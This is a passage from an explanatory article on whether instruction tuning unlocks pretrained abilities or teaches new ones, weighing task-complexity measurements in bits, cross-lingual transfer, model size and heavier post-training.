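Without help, the Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters scored 22.6 on English-to-French translation in BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. A program of 3,992 bits, about 500 bytes, raised the score to 34.4. Instruction following took much more information, with the models needing slightly over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on IFEval, the English test with automatically checkable conditions. That is still tiny compared with terabytes of pretraining data.

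The study's definition of complexity applies to the argument from transfer, although the study didn't test instruction following across languages. Suppose 15,000 English tuning pairs average 100 tokens each, and a base model can compress them to 3 bits per token, for a total of 4.5 million bits, or about 560 kilobytes. If tuning on these pairs makes the model follow Russian instructions well, then the compressed pairs and a short training script are enough to solve the Russian task, even though the pairs contain no Russian. The complexity of that task, given the base model, is therefore at most about 560 kilobytes plus the length of the script.

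English-only transfer would then support the hypothesis, and we wouldn't need to decide whether the skill was new. For a language the model barely knows, such as Icelandic for Llama 2, the program would probably need to include a lot of text in that language, making it much longer. A model could therefore fit the hypothesis in Russian but not in Icelandic.

This approach has a weakness, because a short program can still teach something new. The rules of a simple card game fit into 500 bytes, but someone who reads them for the first time learns a new game. A skeptic can accept every measurement in the study and still argue that English tuning taught a compact new skill, which then transferred to other languages through shared representations. The definition measures how much tuning adds but doesn't settle whether the addition counts as a capability.

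Critics have also pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who cite Raghavendra and Lambert for this objection, answer that a higher target score may require a longer program, which is why the definition includes δ. This resolves the apparent contradiction but makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because they don't say how short the program or how high the score must be.

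### Do larger or better-pretrained models fit the hypothesis better?

Some evidence suggests that it does. In English, the average gap between prompting and instruction tuning was 0.39 points for Ponce and Etchegoyhen's two larger models and 0.91 for versions with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The smaller base models also failed more often in obvious ways, such as writing unrequested code. But prompting with three examples closed about half of the distance to the tuned model at both sizes, so the larger models did better on the remaining gap but not on the share that prompting recovered.

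The task-complexity results are similarly mixed. On grade-school math, the pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score of 67.6%. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed about 50 billion bits to level off at 58.4%. Program lengths differed far less between models on instruction following. The models also differ in their pretraining data, so model size may not be the cause.

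The case for the hypothesis is strong when it comes to knowledge. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was no more consistent across languages than its base model, and the gap in factual accuracy persists after tuning. Further training can improve consistency when it targets the problem, as training designed to align words or mix languages did in other models.

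The skeptics' strongest reply is that the much heavier training developers now use may teach new skills. The researchers' best programs brought the pretrained SmolLM3 to 49.6% on instruction following and 58.4% on math. After its developers' full post-training, the best scores were 70.5% and 82.8%. Even updating the whole pretrained model on the researchers' data didn't close those gaps. Some of the advantage may exist because the post-training included the training data for both tests. But if the rest reflects new skills, the hypothesis that tuning mainly unlocks pretrained abilities describes light tuning on a few thousand examples better than the training behind a current assistant.
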